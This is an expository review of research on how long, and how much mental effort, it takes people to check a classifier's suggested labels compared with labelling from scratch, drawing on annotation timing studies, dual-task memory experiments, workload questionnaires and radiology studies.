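Suppose a checker with a boundary separation (a) of 1.5 sees a dog labelled "canoe", and the drift rate (v) is 3. Then a × v is 4.5, which gives an error rate of 1.1% and a decision time of 0.24 seconds. If the label is "cat" and the drift rate is half as high, a × v is 2.25. The error rate rises to 9.5% and the decision time to 0.40 seconds. These numbers are illustrative, but they resemble the results from Graz, where near misses took about 0.1 seconds longer than unrelated words and errors rose from 1% to 11%.

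The model also shows what it would cost to catch more near misses. A checker can demand more evidence, which widens the boundaries. Doubling the separation has the following effect, again with illustrative numbers:

| Boundary separation | Wrong label | Decision time | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | "Canoe" | 0.24 s | 1.1% |
| 1.5 | "Cat" | 0.40 s | 9.5% |
| 3 | "Canoe" | 0.50 s | 0.01% |
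| 3 | "Cat" | 0.98 s | 1.1% |

The checker has to spend about 2.4 times as long on "cat" to catch it as reliably as they used to catch "canoe". Because they can't tell which labels are near misses until they have examined them, they also spend twice as long on "canoe", where the extra care makes almost no difference.

A checker who expects most labels to be right may start closer to the yes boundary, which makes correct acceptances faster and missed errors more common. With the original separation of 1.5, starting two-thirds of the way from no to yes would raise missed errors from 9.5% to 21% for "cat", where the evidence against the label is weaker, and from 1.1% to 5% for "canoe".

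*Neural representations of visual categories are dynamically tailored to the discrimination required* fitted the model to the decisions of 20 people, who pressed one key for yes and another for no. When the question changed from "is it an animal?" to "is it a bird?", the drift rate fell for animals other than birds, which people now had to reject. It also fell for birds, but the statistical evidence was weaker. It rose for vehicles, since a car resembles a bird even less than it resembles animals in general. Non-decision time increased somewhat for the other animals, so the lower drift rate may not explain all of the delay in rejecting them.

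The boundary separation showed no clear change, so participants apparently didn't demand more evidence for the harder question, even though they knew before each block which question they would have to answer. If checkers behave the same way, they won't automatically take more care when a classifier's mistakes are hard to see.

### How often a checker meets a near miss

The overall detection rate depends on the mix of wrong labels. If a classifier chose its wrong labels at random, near misses would be fairly rare. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include 118 dog breeds, so a random wrong label for a photograph of a husky would be another breed only about 12% of the time.

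A classifier's wrong labels tend to resemble the right one, because classes that share visible features with the correct class also tend to score well. A classifier is more likely to mislabel a Siberian husky as another thick-coated dog than as a canoe. How much more likely depends on the set of classes. If the only classes are "dog", "canoe" and "toaster", no wrong label is close to "dog", but if there are 118 dog breeds, many wrong labels are close to the right one.

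As a rough estimate from the Graz error rates, checkers would accept about 2% of all wrong labels if 12% of those labels were near misses, and about 9% if 80% were. The 80% is only an assumption, and breeds are probably harder to tell apart than the familiar objects in those drawings. But anyone who tests checkers by planting random wrong labels is likely to overestimate how many of the classifier's own mistakes the checkers catch.

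A better classifier's remaining mistakes may not be easier to catch. If training first removes obvious errors such as "canoe", the checker will see fewer wrong labels, but a larger share of them will be foxes and wolves labelled as dogs, which people also tend to mistake for dogs at a glance.

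## Measured times for checking and labelling in annotation work

In Chu's laboratory study, naming a drawing took 1.7 times as long as verifying one. In annotation work, the ratio also depends heavily on the software people use to enter labels. When the label is a class or a grammatical tag, labelling or correcting took 1.5 to 4 times as long as checking in most published timings. But the studies behind these figures compared different things, and some didn't measure labelling from scratch.

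### Confirming a right suggestion and fixing a wrong one

Beck, Killamsetty and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Active Learning*, timed volunteers as they labelled images from four public datasets. (This is a different Beck from the one who studied emissions figures.) CIFAR-10 and STL-10 each contain ten classes of animals and vehicles, SVHN contains digits from house numbers, and UC Merced Land Use contains aerial photographs. Each volunteer labelled about 100 images from each dataset.

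Every image came with a suggested label, which had a 50% chance of being right. If it was right, the volunteer clicked "Next Image". If it was wrong, they first chose the right label from a drop-down menu or typed it into the menu's field. The researchers discarded every image that ended up with a wrong label. For each volunteer and dataset, they compared the average and median times for fixing a wrong suggestion with those for confirming a right one. In most datasets, fixing took 3 to 4 times as long as confirming.

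They used these ratios in a formula for the cost of labelling *n* images with the help of suggestions:

cost = c_v × n_correct + c_a × (n − n_correct)

Here n_correct is the number of images with a right suggestion, c_v is the time needed to verify a right suggestion, and c_a is the time needed to assign a label when the suggestion is wrong. Suppose that verifying takes 1 unit of time and assigning a label takes 3. If 90 out of 100 suggestions are right, the total is 90 + 30 = 120 units. Labelling all 100 images from scratch, at 3 units each, would take 300. If only 20 are right, the total is 20 + 240 = 260 units, still less than 300.

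In the formula, fixing a wrong suggestion takes as long as labelling from scratch. Wrong suggestions therefore add no time and right ones save it, so the formula can never show that suggestions waste time. Beck and colleagues use their 3-to-4 ratio for labelling from scratch as well as for fixing, but every condition in their experiment included suggestions.

Fixing a label probably takes somewhat longer than labelling from scratch with the same menu, because the volunteer has to read and reject the wrong label, and having just read it may slow them slightly. But they also recognise the object while rejecting the label, which someone labelling from scratch has to do too. Even if a wrong suggestion delayed people by as long as it takes to confirm a right one, labelling from scratch would still take 2 to 3 times as long as confirming. The experiment therefore supports a real saving when the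 suggestion is right, though perhaps a smaller one than the headline figure.

Half the suggested labels were wrong, so the volunteers had good reason to look carefully. With a classifier that is right nine times out of ten, people would probably confirm labels faster, partly because they would look less closely. Beck and colleagues do not say how their tool selected the wrong labels. If it selected them at random, the volunteers probably saw fewer near misses than a real classifier would produce.

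Discarding the mislabelled images probably also inflates the average time for wrong suggestions, because that average covers only successful fixes. If a volunteer hurriedly accepted "cat" for a dog, that quick response did not count towards it. The ratio doesn't measure how many wrong suggestions the volunteers accepted, so a tool could score well even if its users accepted a large share of the classifier's mistakes.

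The researchers then used their ratios in simulations of active learning, a method in which a model picks out the images that would be most useful to label. When they assumed that fixing a guess took three times as long as confirming one, showing annotators the model's guesses let them label 1.15 to 1.4 times as many CIFAR-10 images in the same time. By the formula, a gain of that size means that only about 20% to 43% of the guesses were right. Active learning tends to select images that are hard for the model, so the guesses for those images tend to be poor.

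Other simulations used datasets with 100 classes of objects, 200 species of birds and 120 breeds of dogs, but the timing experiment included none of these. A longer menu would make fixing slower, but most people would also take longer to confirm "Siberian husky" than "dog". The ratio for dog breeds could therefore be higher or lower than the one for CIFAR-10.

### How much of the time goes on entering the label

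In *Fast Object Class Labelling via Speech*, Gygli and Ferrari show how much time a menu can add to labelling from scratch. Their annotators marked one object of each class they could see in photographs from COCO, a dataset with 80 classes of everyday objects. Five crowd workers found the symbol for the class in a two-level menu and dragged it onto the object. Another group clicked on the object and said its name, which speech recognition software turned into a label.

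The workers with the menu took 29.9 seconds per photograph and spent 61% of that time searching the menu (14.8 seconds) and dragging symbols (3.4 seconds). The workers who spoke took 13.1 seconds per photograph. Each label took 11.5 seconds with the menu and 4.5 seconds with speech. Accuracy was similar. The speakers found 83.9% of the classes present and 87.3% of their labels were right, compared with 84.7% and 89.3% for the menu users.

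Neither group saw any suggested labels. The menu users took about 2.6 times as long per label as the speakers. Beck and colleagues found that fixing a label took 3 to 4 times as long as confirming one. If speech reduced their volunteers' fixing times by the same factor of 2.6, that ratio would fall to between 1.2 and 1.6. The real reduction would probably be smaller, since a menu of ten classes takes less searching than one of 80. Still, much of the time annotators save by accepting a suggestion may be time they would have spent in the menu, and better software could save some of it without suggesting labels.

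Speaking the labels requires more training, because annotators have to memorise the class names. For a set of 200 classes, training took 1.6 hours with speech and one hour with the menu. The speech recognition software also needed a list of the class names to work well. Its top result for a COCO class name was correct 93% of the time with the list and 70% without it.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *A Taught-Obesrve-Ask (TOA) Method for Object Detection with Critical Supervision*, measured an average of 2.4 seconds for typing the name of a class. They took a figure of 1.6 seconds for answering a yes/no question from earlier work. By these figures, typing takes only 1.5 times as long, but they give few details of their trials, and a person who already knows which word to type has finished the difficult part of labelling.

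### Checking a box and drawing one

Much larger savings appear in studies of bounding boxes, the rectangles that show where an object is in a photograph. Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2016), in *We don't need no bounding-boxes*, had a program propose boxes and asked five annotators from their university to accept or reject them. The annotators saw all the images of one class one after another, and pressed 1 for yes or 0 for no. They were supposed to accept a box if the area it shared with the ideal box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

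Checking a box took 1.6 seconds on average, and about 2.2 seconds when the box's overlap with the object was close to the limit. The drawing times come from a separate study of crowd workers, who needed 26 seconds per box, or 42 seconds with quality control. On those figures, drawing takes 16 to 26 times as long as checking.

We can infer little from this ratio about naming a class. Drawing a box takes time even when a person immediately recognizes a dog, because they have to place the edges precisely around it, whereas selecting "dog" requires no such precision. The annotators who checked boxes also knew the class in advance and judged only the box's position. Checking produced rougher results than drawing, since annotators could accept a box that overlapped only moderately with the ideal one.

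The time saved over the whole project was also smaller than the ratio suggests, because each time annotators rejected a box, the program proposed another that someone had to check. Checking took 5.8 hours in total. At 1.6 seconds per check, that is roughly 13,000 checks, or nearly three for every box that annotators would otherwise have drawn. Drawing the boxes would have taken 33 to 53 hours, so checking was six to nine times faster overall. The program trained on checked boxes was also less accurate than one trained on hand-drawn boxes, scoring 45% instead of 51% on a standard measure of object detection.

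Annotators were wrong in 14.8% of their yes answers and 8.5% of their no answers. Nearly half of all the errors involved objects that took up less than a tenth of the image. In another version of the task, annotators were also asked what was wrong with each rejected box, for example whether it contained only part of the object. This helped the program find objects in fewer attempts, but each box took 2.4 seconds. The extra time per answer outweighed the benefit, and the annotators spent 7.7 hours in total.

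### When several people check each item

Dataset builders often ask several people to check the same label, which can use up most of the time that checking saves. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) had people check whether boxes in street scenes contained a pedestrian, with "can't see" as a third option. An answer took about 3.4 seconds, while drawing a box had taken 44.1 seconds, so a single check was about 13 times as fast. But the researchers collected eleven answers for each box, which took 37.9 seconds in total and saved only 14% of the drawing time.

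They also split the question in two, asking whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing. Each answer took about 2.6 seconds, but every box needed 22 answers, which came to 57 seconds per box.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, published in September 2026, gives more recent timings from a task that is closer to reviewing a classifier's labels. Annotators saw an object in a box and a proposed class. They clicked on the class if it was right, and otherwise selected the correct one or "can't solve". An answer took 1.7 to 2.3 seconds on average, depending on the dataset. The standard eleven answers per object took 16.5 to 21.1 seconds in total, although the annotators could work on the same object at different times.

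Annotators averaged 1.7 seconds per answer on Cityscapes, which has eight classes, and 2.3 seconds on COCO, which has 80. These averages combine quick confirmations with slower corrections, so they don't show how much faster confirming was. They do suggest that most answers were confirmations, because a list ten times as long would probably have slowed annotators more if they had often needed to search for the right class. However, the photographs in the two datasets also differ.

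Ambiguous objects took longer. When the first eleven annotators disagreed about an object, the researchers collected more answers. Objects with 22 answers took 2.1 to 2.4 seconds per answer, compared with 1.5 to 1.9 seconds for objects with only eleven. Papadopoulos and colleagues found a similar increase for borderline boxes. With more answers and more time per answer, an ambiguous object took two and a half to three times as much annotator time as a clear one.

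### Many quick checks, and very quick ones

Checking every possible label can take longer than labelling from scratch, even when each check is quick. Gygli and Ferrari cite an estimate by Krishna and colleagues (2016) that asking a separate yes/no question about each of 200 classes would take close to six minutes per photograph, or about 1.8 seconds per question. Annotators who labelled by speaking took 12 seconds per photograph with the same 200 classes, which is about 30 times as fast. An average photograph in that dataset contains only 1.6 of the classes, so the answer to nearly all the yes/no questions would be no. People also take longer to establish that an object is absent from a scene than to confirm that it is there.

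A classifier can shorten the list of classes to check, as it did for Open Images, but it may leave out classes that are in the photograph. According to Gygli and Ferrari, the Open Images annotators typically checked ten classes out of 600, and the process found only 59% of the classes present.

In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna and colleagues tried to make each check faster by accepting that workers would make mistakes. Workers watched a rapid stream of images and pressed a key whenever they saw what they were looking for. The image had often gone by the time they responded, so the researchers showed the images to several workers in different orders and used a statistical model of reaction times to work out which image each key press referred to. The method was often about ten times as fast as ordinary majority voting.

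This approach seems best suited to labels that people can judge at a glance. In Macé's experiment, people who saw photographs only briefly sometimes mistook foxes and wolves for dogs. Combining several workers' answers can remove errors that differ between workers, but it helps less if most of them mistake the same fox for a dog.

### Correcting a machine's labels in text

Studies of text come closer to the comparison missing from Beck's experiment, because the same people labelled from scratch and corrected a machine's labels. In 1993, Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz described how they built the Penn Treebank, a large collection of American English in which every word has a part-of-speech tag, such as "adjective" or "adverb". They used 36 such tags, plus 12 for punctuation and other symbols. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics each tagged four texts of about 2,000 words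 by hand, then corrected four other texts that a program had already tagged.

Tagging by hand took 44 minutes per 1,000 words (about 2.6 seconds per word), while correcting took 20 minutes (about 1.2 seconds per word). The corrected texts were also more accurate, with 4.0% of their tags wrong compared with 5.4% for the texts tagged by hand. Annotators disagreed with each other on 4.1% of words when correcting and 7.2% when tagging by hand.

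*First Steps Towards an Annotated Database of American English* (Marcus, Santorini and Magerman, 1990), an earlier account of the same experiment, shows that the design favoured correction in several ways. All the annotators tagged first, so they had more practice by the time they started correcting. They had also trained for 15 hours to correct but only six to tag. The times in that account cover just three of the four annotators, and one of those three had designed the set of tags. Correction remained about as fast in everyday work, taking 18 minutes per 1,000 words over more than 400,000 words, or 21 minutes including idle time. There was no such follow-up for tagging by hand, so practice might have narrowed the gap.

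Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, used a better-balanced design for a harder task. Their four annotators linked each word in Czech sentences to the word it grammatically depends on and labelled the relationship, for example as subject or object. Each person annotated four texts of 1,250 words from scratch and corrected a program's analysis of four others. For every text, one pair of annotators corrected the program's analysis and the other pair annotated from scratch.

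Annotating from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long as correcting, on average. Accuracy was about the same. Without any other aids, annotators got both the link and its label right for 95.0% of words when correcting and 94.5% when starting from scratch. The time saved varied widely between people. One annotator took 2.4 times as long from scratch and another only 1.1 times as long, and correcting was slower in two of the 16 comparisons. The ratio based on everyone's total minutes is only about 1.4, because the person who saved the largest share of their time was one of the two faster annotators, whose minutes make up less of the total.

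Annotating a word from scratch took about nine seconds in this study, compared with 2.6 seconds in the Penn experiment. Annotators probably spent much of the extra time understanding the sentence, which they have to do even if the program's analysis is right. That would explain why suggestions saved a smaller share of the time here than for part-of-speech tags.

### The timings side by side

Times in the table are per item unless noted otherwise. The ratio is the time for labelling or correcting divided by the time for checking, except in the speech row, where it compares two ways of labelling.

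| Task | Checking time | Labelling or correction time | Ratio | What was compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class of an image (Beck and colleagues) | Ratios only | Ratios only | 3–4 | Confirming a right suggestion; fixing a wrong one |
| Class of an object (Wu and colleagues) | 1.6 s | 2.4 s | 1.5 | Yes/no answer (from earlier work); typing a class name |
| Classes in a photograph (Gygli and Ferrari) | None | 4.5 s by speech, 11.5 s by menu | 2.6 | Two ways of labelling from scratch |
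| Class of a boxed object (*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*) | 1.7–2.3 s, including corrections | Not separate | None | Confirming or replacing a proposed class |
| Position of a box (Papadopoulos and colleagues) | 1.6 s | 26–42 s | 16–26 | Yes/no answer; drawing a box (from another study) |
| Pedestrian in a box (Penquitt and colleagues) | 3.4 s per answer, 37.9 s for eleven | 44.1 s | 13 per answer, 1.2 per box | Yes/no answer; drawing a box |
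| Part-of-speech tags (Marcus and colleagues) | 20 min per 1,000 words | 44 min per 1,000 words | 2.2 | Correcting a program's tags; tagging from scratch |
| Sentence structure (Mikulová and colleagues) | About 2.2 hours per 1,250 words | About 3.1 hours per 1,250 words | Almost 1.7 (1.4 by total time) | Correcting a program's analysis; annotating from scratch |

The ratios for text look lower than Beck's partly because they include the time spent fixing the program's mistakes. Beck's formula can separate that time from the time spent confirming correct tags. In the texts that the Penn annotators corrected, the program's tags differed from the reference tags for 7.8% of words. If fixing a tag took as long as tagging a word from scratch, confirming a correct tag took about 1.1 seconds. Tagging from scratch then took about 2.5 times as long as confirming, which is closer to Beck's 3 to 4.

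A team can't assume that its own ratio will match any of these. In *Active Learning with a Human In The Loop*, Clancy, Bayer and Kozierok (2012) timed eight colleagues as they corrected a program's attempts to tag the names of people, places and organisations. The number of edits predicted fairly well how long a passage would take, as Beck's formula would suggest. But times varied widely, and the passages that slowed one person down did not necessarily slow the others. One participant reported that fixing the results of a stray click could take more effort than annotating the passage from scratch.

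## Mental effort as distinct from time

Much of the time a correct suggestion saves may be time spent searching a menu, which is probably the least demanding part of the job. Without that search, annotators make a judgement every second or two, with few natural pauses. Checking can therefore be more tiring per minute even when it takes less time per item.

Translators face a similar change when they correct machine translations instead of translating from scratch. Hans Krings, who studied this work, distinguished three kinds of effort: temporal (the time taken), technical (the deleting and typing) and cognitive (the reading, comparing and deciding). A translator may think hard about a whole sentence and then change only one word. The third premise, that checking imposes a lower cognitive load, concerns only cognitive effort.

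### How researchers measure effort

One way to measure mental effort is to give people a second task, such as pressing keys to classify tones as high or low while they name pictures. As *Dual-tasking while using two languages* explains, the method assumes that both tasks draw on the same limited attention, so people respond to the tones more slowly when naming becomes harder. The result depends on which second task the researchers choose. In *Divided attention and memory* (2000), students recalled lists of words while doing another task, and tasks involving words interfered with recall more than watching for digits did. A second task that involves words could similarly exaggerate the effort of naming.

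Pupils widen slightly when people think harder, and a camera can record this without interrupting them. *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems* describes pupil size as an indicator of cognitive load. But pupils also respond to light, so a bright photograph after a dark one makes them narrow whether or not it is harder to label. Eye trackers also record where people look and for how long, though a long look can mean difficulty or thoroughness.

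Brain recordings can show when or where activity changes. Heidekum's near misses, for example, produced extra activity in areas that earlier studies had linked to demanding tasks. However, the recordings pick up every difference between two conditions. In *Neurophysiological Modulations of Non-Verbal and Verbal Dual-Tasks Interference during Word Planning*, people named pictures either in silence or while hearing sounds. Their brain responses differed about 400 ms after the picture appeared, probably just because they heard sounds in only one condition. A checker sees a word that someone labelling from scratch doesn't, so recordings from the two tasks would differ even if the tasks were equally hard.

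The most common questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland developed in 1988. People rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, their effort, their performance and their frustration. Many researchers average the six ratings. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) cites a warning that a single overall score can hide what caused the workload. For example, a slow menu that raises frustration can affect the score as much as a difficult image that raises mental demand.

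*GazeMind* (2026) had people report their cognitive load aloud every 15 to 30 seconds, because such ratings are most valid when given during the task. Most annotation studies ask for them afterwards. A low rating could mean either that the task was easy or that the person had stopped doing it properly.

### Recall and recognition with a second task

The best evidence that recognising an answer takes less attention than producing one comes from memory research. In four experiments reported in *The effects of divided attention on encoding and retrieval processes* (1996), Fergus Craik and his colleagues had people listen to lists of words or word pairs and later try to remember them, sometimes while also pressing keys in response to a changing display. In free recall, people produced as many words as they could. In cued recall, they heard one word of a pair and supplied the other. In recognition,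 they judged whether they had heard a word before.

Doing the second task during the memory test reduced the number of words people remembered only slightly, if at all, but it slowed their responses on the second task. Naveh-Benjamin, Craik and colleagues (2000) report in *Asymmetry between encoding and retrieval processes* that this slowing was greatest for free recall, smaller for cued recall and smallest for recognition. Judged by the memory scores alone, remembering would have seemed to take almost no attention.

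A later experiment found the opposite order. In *Effects of divided attention at encoding and retrieval*, Craik, Eftekhari and Binns (2018) had 48 students listen to a stream of digits and respond whenever they heard three odd digits in a row. In the recall test, the students had a minute to write down words from a list of 18. In the recognition test, they saw 72 words, half of them new, and pressed a key for each one they remembered or found familiar, which brought up the next word immediately. If they thought a word was new, they did nothing and waited four seconds for the next.

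| | Digit task alone | During recall | During recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit targets detected | 96% | 73% | 62% |
| Loss, in percentage points | – | 23 | 34 |
| Words recalled or judged per minute | – | 4.2 | 22.5 |

Craik and his co-authors favour the pace of the recognition test as the explanation. Students took only about 1.5 seconds to recognise a word, and each key press brought up another, so the test kept them fully occupied. The researchers had first suspected that students ran out of words to recall and turned their attention to the digits, but the students detected about as many targets in the second half of the minute (72%) as in the first (71%).

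Dividing each loss in the table by the number of words per minute gives an estimate of attention per word, which is 5.4 for recalling and 1.5 for judging. By this rough measure, recalling a word took between three and four times as much attention as judging one. But the students judged more than five times as many words per minute as they recalled, so judging took more of their attention overall.

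In a second experiment, 24 people decided whether pairs of words were the same pairs they had studied, while also doing a key-pressing task. The researchers told them which task to prioritise. The priority didn't affect how accurately they recognised the pairs, but they generally took longer to decide when they responded faster on the other task. A distracted checker might similarly stay accurate by slowing down, but would probably make more errors if the time per label were fixed.

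### From remembered words to visible objects

These memory experiments are only a rough guide to labelling. A person recalling a list has to search their memory with little to guide them, but an annotator can see the dog, and the sight of it brings the word to mind. Labelling is therefore closer to cued recall, which took less measured effort than free recall. Checking also differs from the recognition test, because a checker compares a word with a picture instead of deciding whether they have seen the word before.

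Naming a visible object takes some attention. In *Interference in speaking while hearing and vice versa*, 19 people named pictures 29 to 38 ms more slowly when they also had to listen for a particular syllable, and their accuracy fell from 89% to 85–86%. *No evidence that selection is resource-demanding* found that people naming pictures in their second language were slower and less accurate when a simultaneous memory task was harder. Neither experiment had people check a label, so they can't show how much attention that would have saved.

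A suggested label may save little mental effort for everyday objects, because "dog" comes to mind easily. The name of a rare breed may be harder to recall, so a suggestion should save more effort, but only if the checker knows what the breed looks like.

Distraction may also affect some checks more than others. *Investigating effects of divided attention at test on memory accessibility and precision* (Ünver and Günseli, 2026) describes an experiment in which people had heard words in different voices. A second task impaired their memory of which person had spoken a word, but not of whether the speaker was a man or a woman. By analogy, a distracted checker might still reject the label "canoe" for a husky but accept "wolf", because rejecting "wolf" depends on finer details.

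### Rated workload when people review suggestions

Few studies directly compare the mental effort of verifying a single class label with that of labelling from scratch. The ideal experiment would measure the same people's workload as they did both tasks on similar items. The closest studies involve more complicated annotation, or suggestions that came with other help.

Neuberger, van der Aa and colleagues (2024), in *Assisted Data Annotation for Business Process Information Extraction from Textual Documents*, had 31 people annotate descriptions of business processes, such as repairing a computer. Participants marked the people, activities and objects, then linked them to show who did what and in which order. Everyone worked on four two-sentence passages under different conditions, and the researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour any condition. In one condition, a program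 suggested annotations, which participants could confirm, edit or discard.

Suggestions reduced ratings of mental demand by 35%, effort by 34% and frustration by 51% compared with working unaided. People were also about 24 seconds faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. So effort can fall without a reliable saving in time, and the reverse can also happen.

The participants don't seem to have achieved this by accepting every suggestion, because their annotations were more accurate than both the program's suggestions and their own unaided annotations. But suggestions helped more in this task than they would in labelling a photograph. Two sentences could contain 14 items to mark and about as many links between them, so accepting correct suggestions saved a lot of clicking as well as thinking. The participants also knew when they were getting help, which may have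 influenced their ratings.

Smaller studies have had similar results. In *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025), nine people identified the moral arguments in social media posts about vaccination. Five described the task as very hard unaided and easy when a language model supplied labels with explanations. All nine said this help reduced their cognitive load. The explanations may account for much of the reduction, so labels alone might help less.

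*onPanda* (2026) presents a tool for correcting a language model's text word by word. Three annotators rated its workload at 3.1 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.4 and 6.8 for two other annotation tools. One annotator complained that ranking responses instead meant keeping a very long text in mind. Correcting text may therefore be easier than comparing whole responses, but the annotators did not rate writing the text from scratch.

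The largest experiment measured self-reported confidence instead of workload. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowd workers assign themes to quotes from community conversations. In the main dataset, workers without suggestions took 54 seconds per quote, while those with suggestions took between 66 and 91 seconds, depending on the format and the language model, partly because they also had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the others.

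### Medical images and clinical notes

Doctors' experience with AI is more mixed. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of 2,885 health professionals. Only three of the studies involved medical images. In one of these, radiologists' NASA-TLX scores did not change significantly when they began using a program that marks suspicious areas on prostate scans, but their average reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes. Elsewhere in the review, a program that warned emergency staff about possible sepsis raised their workload from 43 to 57 points.

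The clearest reductions in effort came from AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft notes for the doctor to review. Reviewing these drafts is fairly similar to checking a label instead of producing one. Gong and colleagues combined two studies and found that ratings of effort fell by about 1.3 standard deviations. Mental demand fell by the same amount on average, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change or even an increase. The doctors were also volunteers and early adopters of the technology. Scribes clearly save typing, but whether reviewing a note takes less thought than writing one is less certain.

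Eye tracking gives some idea of how people review suggestions. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes around possible tumours. The researchers told them that the boxes came from an AI system with 80% sensitivity and specificity. When a box correctly marked a tumour, the radiologists looked at the tumour 1.3 seconds sooner but spent 4.9 seconds longer on the X-ray. Their eyes also travelled further and covered more of the lungs.

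The boxes apparently made searching easier and encouraged more checking. However, all three radiologists read the X-rays with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so they may have been faster the second time partly because of practice. Matsumoto and colleagues contrast their results with those of *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, an eye-tracking study of mammograms. In that study, AI support led radiologists to look longer at suspicious areas but cover less of the breast, and their accuracy improved. The same kind of help can therefore widen or narrow a search, and neither result directly measures how hard the radiologists were thinking.

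### What happens over a long session

None of these experiments reproduces a full day of checking. Watching for rare signals, which psychologists have studied since the 1940s, may be a closer parallel. Norman Mackworth wanted to know why radar operators missed targets, so he had people watch a pointer move in small steps around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of these after the first half-hour, though the jumps were easy to see for anyone paying attention.

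People who monitor for occasional signals tend to miss more of them as time passes, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Monitoring looks restful, but people who rated it on the NASA-TLX for Joel Warm and other researchers reported high workload, especially mental demand and frustration. Some psychologists think sustained attention uses up a limited resource. Others think the work is too monotonous to hold people's attention, so their minds wander.

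Checkers may be less vulnerable than Mackworth's participants because they respond to every item. But if nearly all the labels are right, they press "yes" again and again, and a wrong label becomes the rare signal. Gong and colleagues suggest that supervising clinical AI may take more effort than the AI saves. This is still a hypothesis, since none of the studies they reviewed measured the burden of verification with a validated questionnaire.

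Pace matters as well as monotony. *Radiologist burnout* defines a radiologist's workload as the number, size and complexity of examinations per unit of time, so reading more examinations per hour increases the workload even if each takes less effort. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, 11 radiologists read 18,680 chest X-rays, taking 13.3 seconds each with AI and 14.8 seconds without. If they used the time saved to read more X-rays, they would read about 11% more per hour.

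With the extra X-rays, the reader would also see more difficult cases in the hour and spend less of it on easy ones. AI saved 2.3 seconds when it found nothing abnormal, but no time when it flagged something. The averages imply that it flagged about a third of the X-rays. The flagged X-rays would take up about 45% of reading time with AI, compared with 40% without, because the easier ones would go faster.

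Someone working continuously at the speeds of Chu's participants would verify 1.7 times as many drawings per hour as they could name. Verifying would therefore reduce their hourly effort only if each drawing took less than about 60% as much effort to verify as to name. If verifying a label were three times as fast as labelling from scratch, it would have to take less than a third as much effort per item.

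This matters less to someone who has a fixed batch of 1,000 photographs and can stop when it is finished. If each check takes less effort, the whole batch probably does too, at least if it is short enough for them to stay attentive. Someone working a fixed eight-hour shift checks more photographs instead of finishing earlier.

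## When checking requires working out the label anyway

Checking a label saves the most effort when people can compare it directly with the item and look for a conflict. Someone who sees a photograph of a dog labelled "cat" can notice that the muzzle is too long and reject the label without deciding what the animal is. If direct comparison doesn't settle the question, they have to work out the label themselves and then see whether it matches the proposed one. This involves every step of labelling from scratch except giving the final response.

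### What is left to save

If responding means finding a class in a long menu, skipping that step can still save a lot of time. With three or four classes there is little to skip. Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Annotating Ambiguous Images*, report how much faster people labelled five sets of images when software proposed a class for each one:

| Images | Classes | Speed-up | Influence of the proposal (0 to 1) |
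|---|---|---|---|
| Vertebrae | 4 | 1.2 times | 0.11 |
| Mouse bones | 3 | 1.4 times | 0.36 |
| Turkeys | 3 | 1.5 times | 0.22 |
| Everyday animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 2.5 times | 0.10 |
| Plankton | 10 | 4.4 times | 0.58 |

Proposals sped people up more with ten classes than with three or four, as we would expect if people worked out the class either way and the proposal mainly saved them from selecting it. But the datasets differ in other ways. About 90% of the vertebrae belonged to a single class, so annotators could guess the likely answer without a proposal. In the last column, 0 means proposals had no effect on people's answers and 1 means people always followed them. Proposals influenced the plankton annotators most, so some of their speed probably came from accepting proposals without checking them.

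The two methods also produce different errors. Suppose a checker working alone names 90% of animals correctly. If they work out every label and reject any that differs from their own, they will wrongly reject 10% of the correct labels. They will accept a wrong label only when they make the same mistake as the classifier, so if half of their mistakes match the classifier's, they will accept 5% of the wrong labels. By contrast, Heidekum's students, who could probably judge most of the drawings by direct comparison, rejected only 2% of the right words but accepted 11% of the near misses.

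A study of school-level maths problems suggests that people often check an answer without working it out themselves. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), 195 people each solved three problems and graded solutions to nine others. Participants solved 81% of the problems. When grading, they accepted 83% of the sound solutions and marked down 80% of those with wrong answers. If they had solved each problem first, they would have caught nearly all the wrong answers, because even their own mistaken answers would rarely have matched the ones they were grading. They also spent significantly less time grading than solving, so many probably judged the solution as written.

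### What the checker has to know

Direct comparison works for the dog labelled "cat" because everyone knows what cats look like. One conflict is enough to reject a label, but a label that matches the image may still be wrong because other labels could match too. If a photograph of a small brown bird is labelled as a sparrow species the checker has never learned, they can look up a picture of the species and see that it resembles the bird. They still don't know whether other sparrows resemble it just as well, or which markings would tell them apart. To accept the label with confidence, they need to know the alternatives, which is most of what they would need to name the bird themselves.

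Occupation codes raise a similar problem even when the checker understands every word. Suppose a census form says "I run the kitchen at a primary school" and a classifier has given the job a three-digit code, which the checker has to look up. If the code is for bus drivers, the checker can reject it at once, but if it is for cooks, they have to find out whether the coding rules count somebody who runs a kitchen as a cook or as a catering manager. Once they have read both definitions and chosen between them, they have coded the job themselves, and the suggestion has saved them only the typing. Checkers who don't compare the definitions will probably miss mistakes, as people did in the emissions-table experiment when an error depended on a rule.

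An experienced coder may know the common codes by heart. They can check labels faster than a novice, but they can also code from scratch faster, so experience doesn't necessarily make checking the better option.

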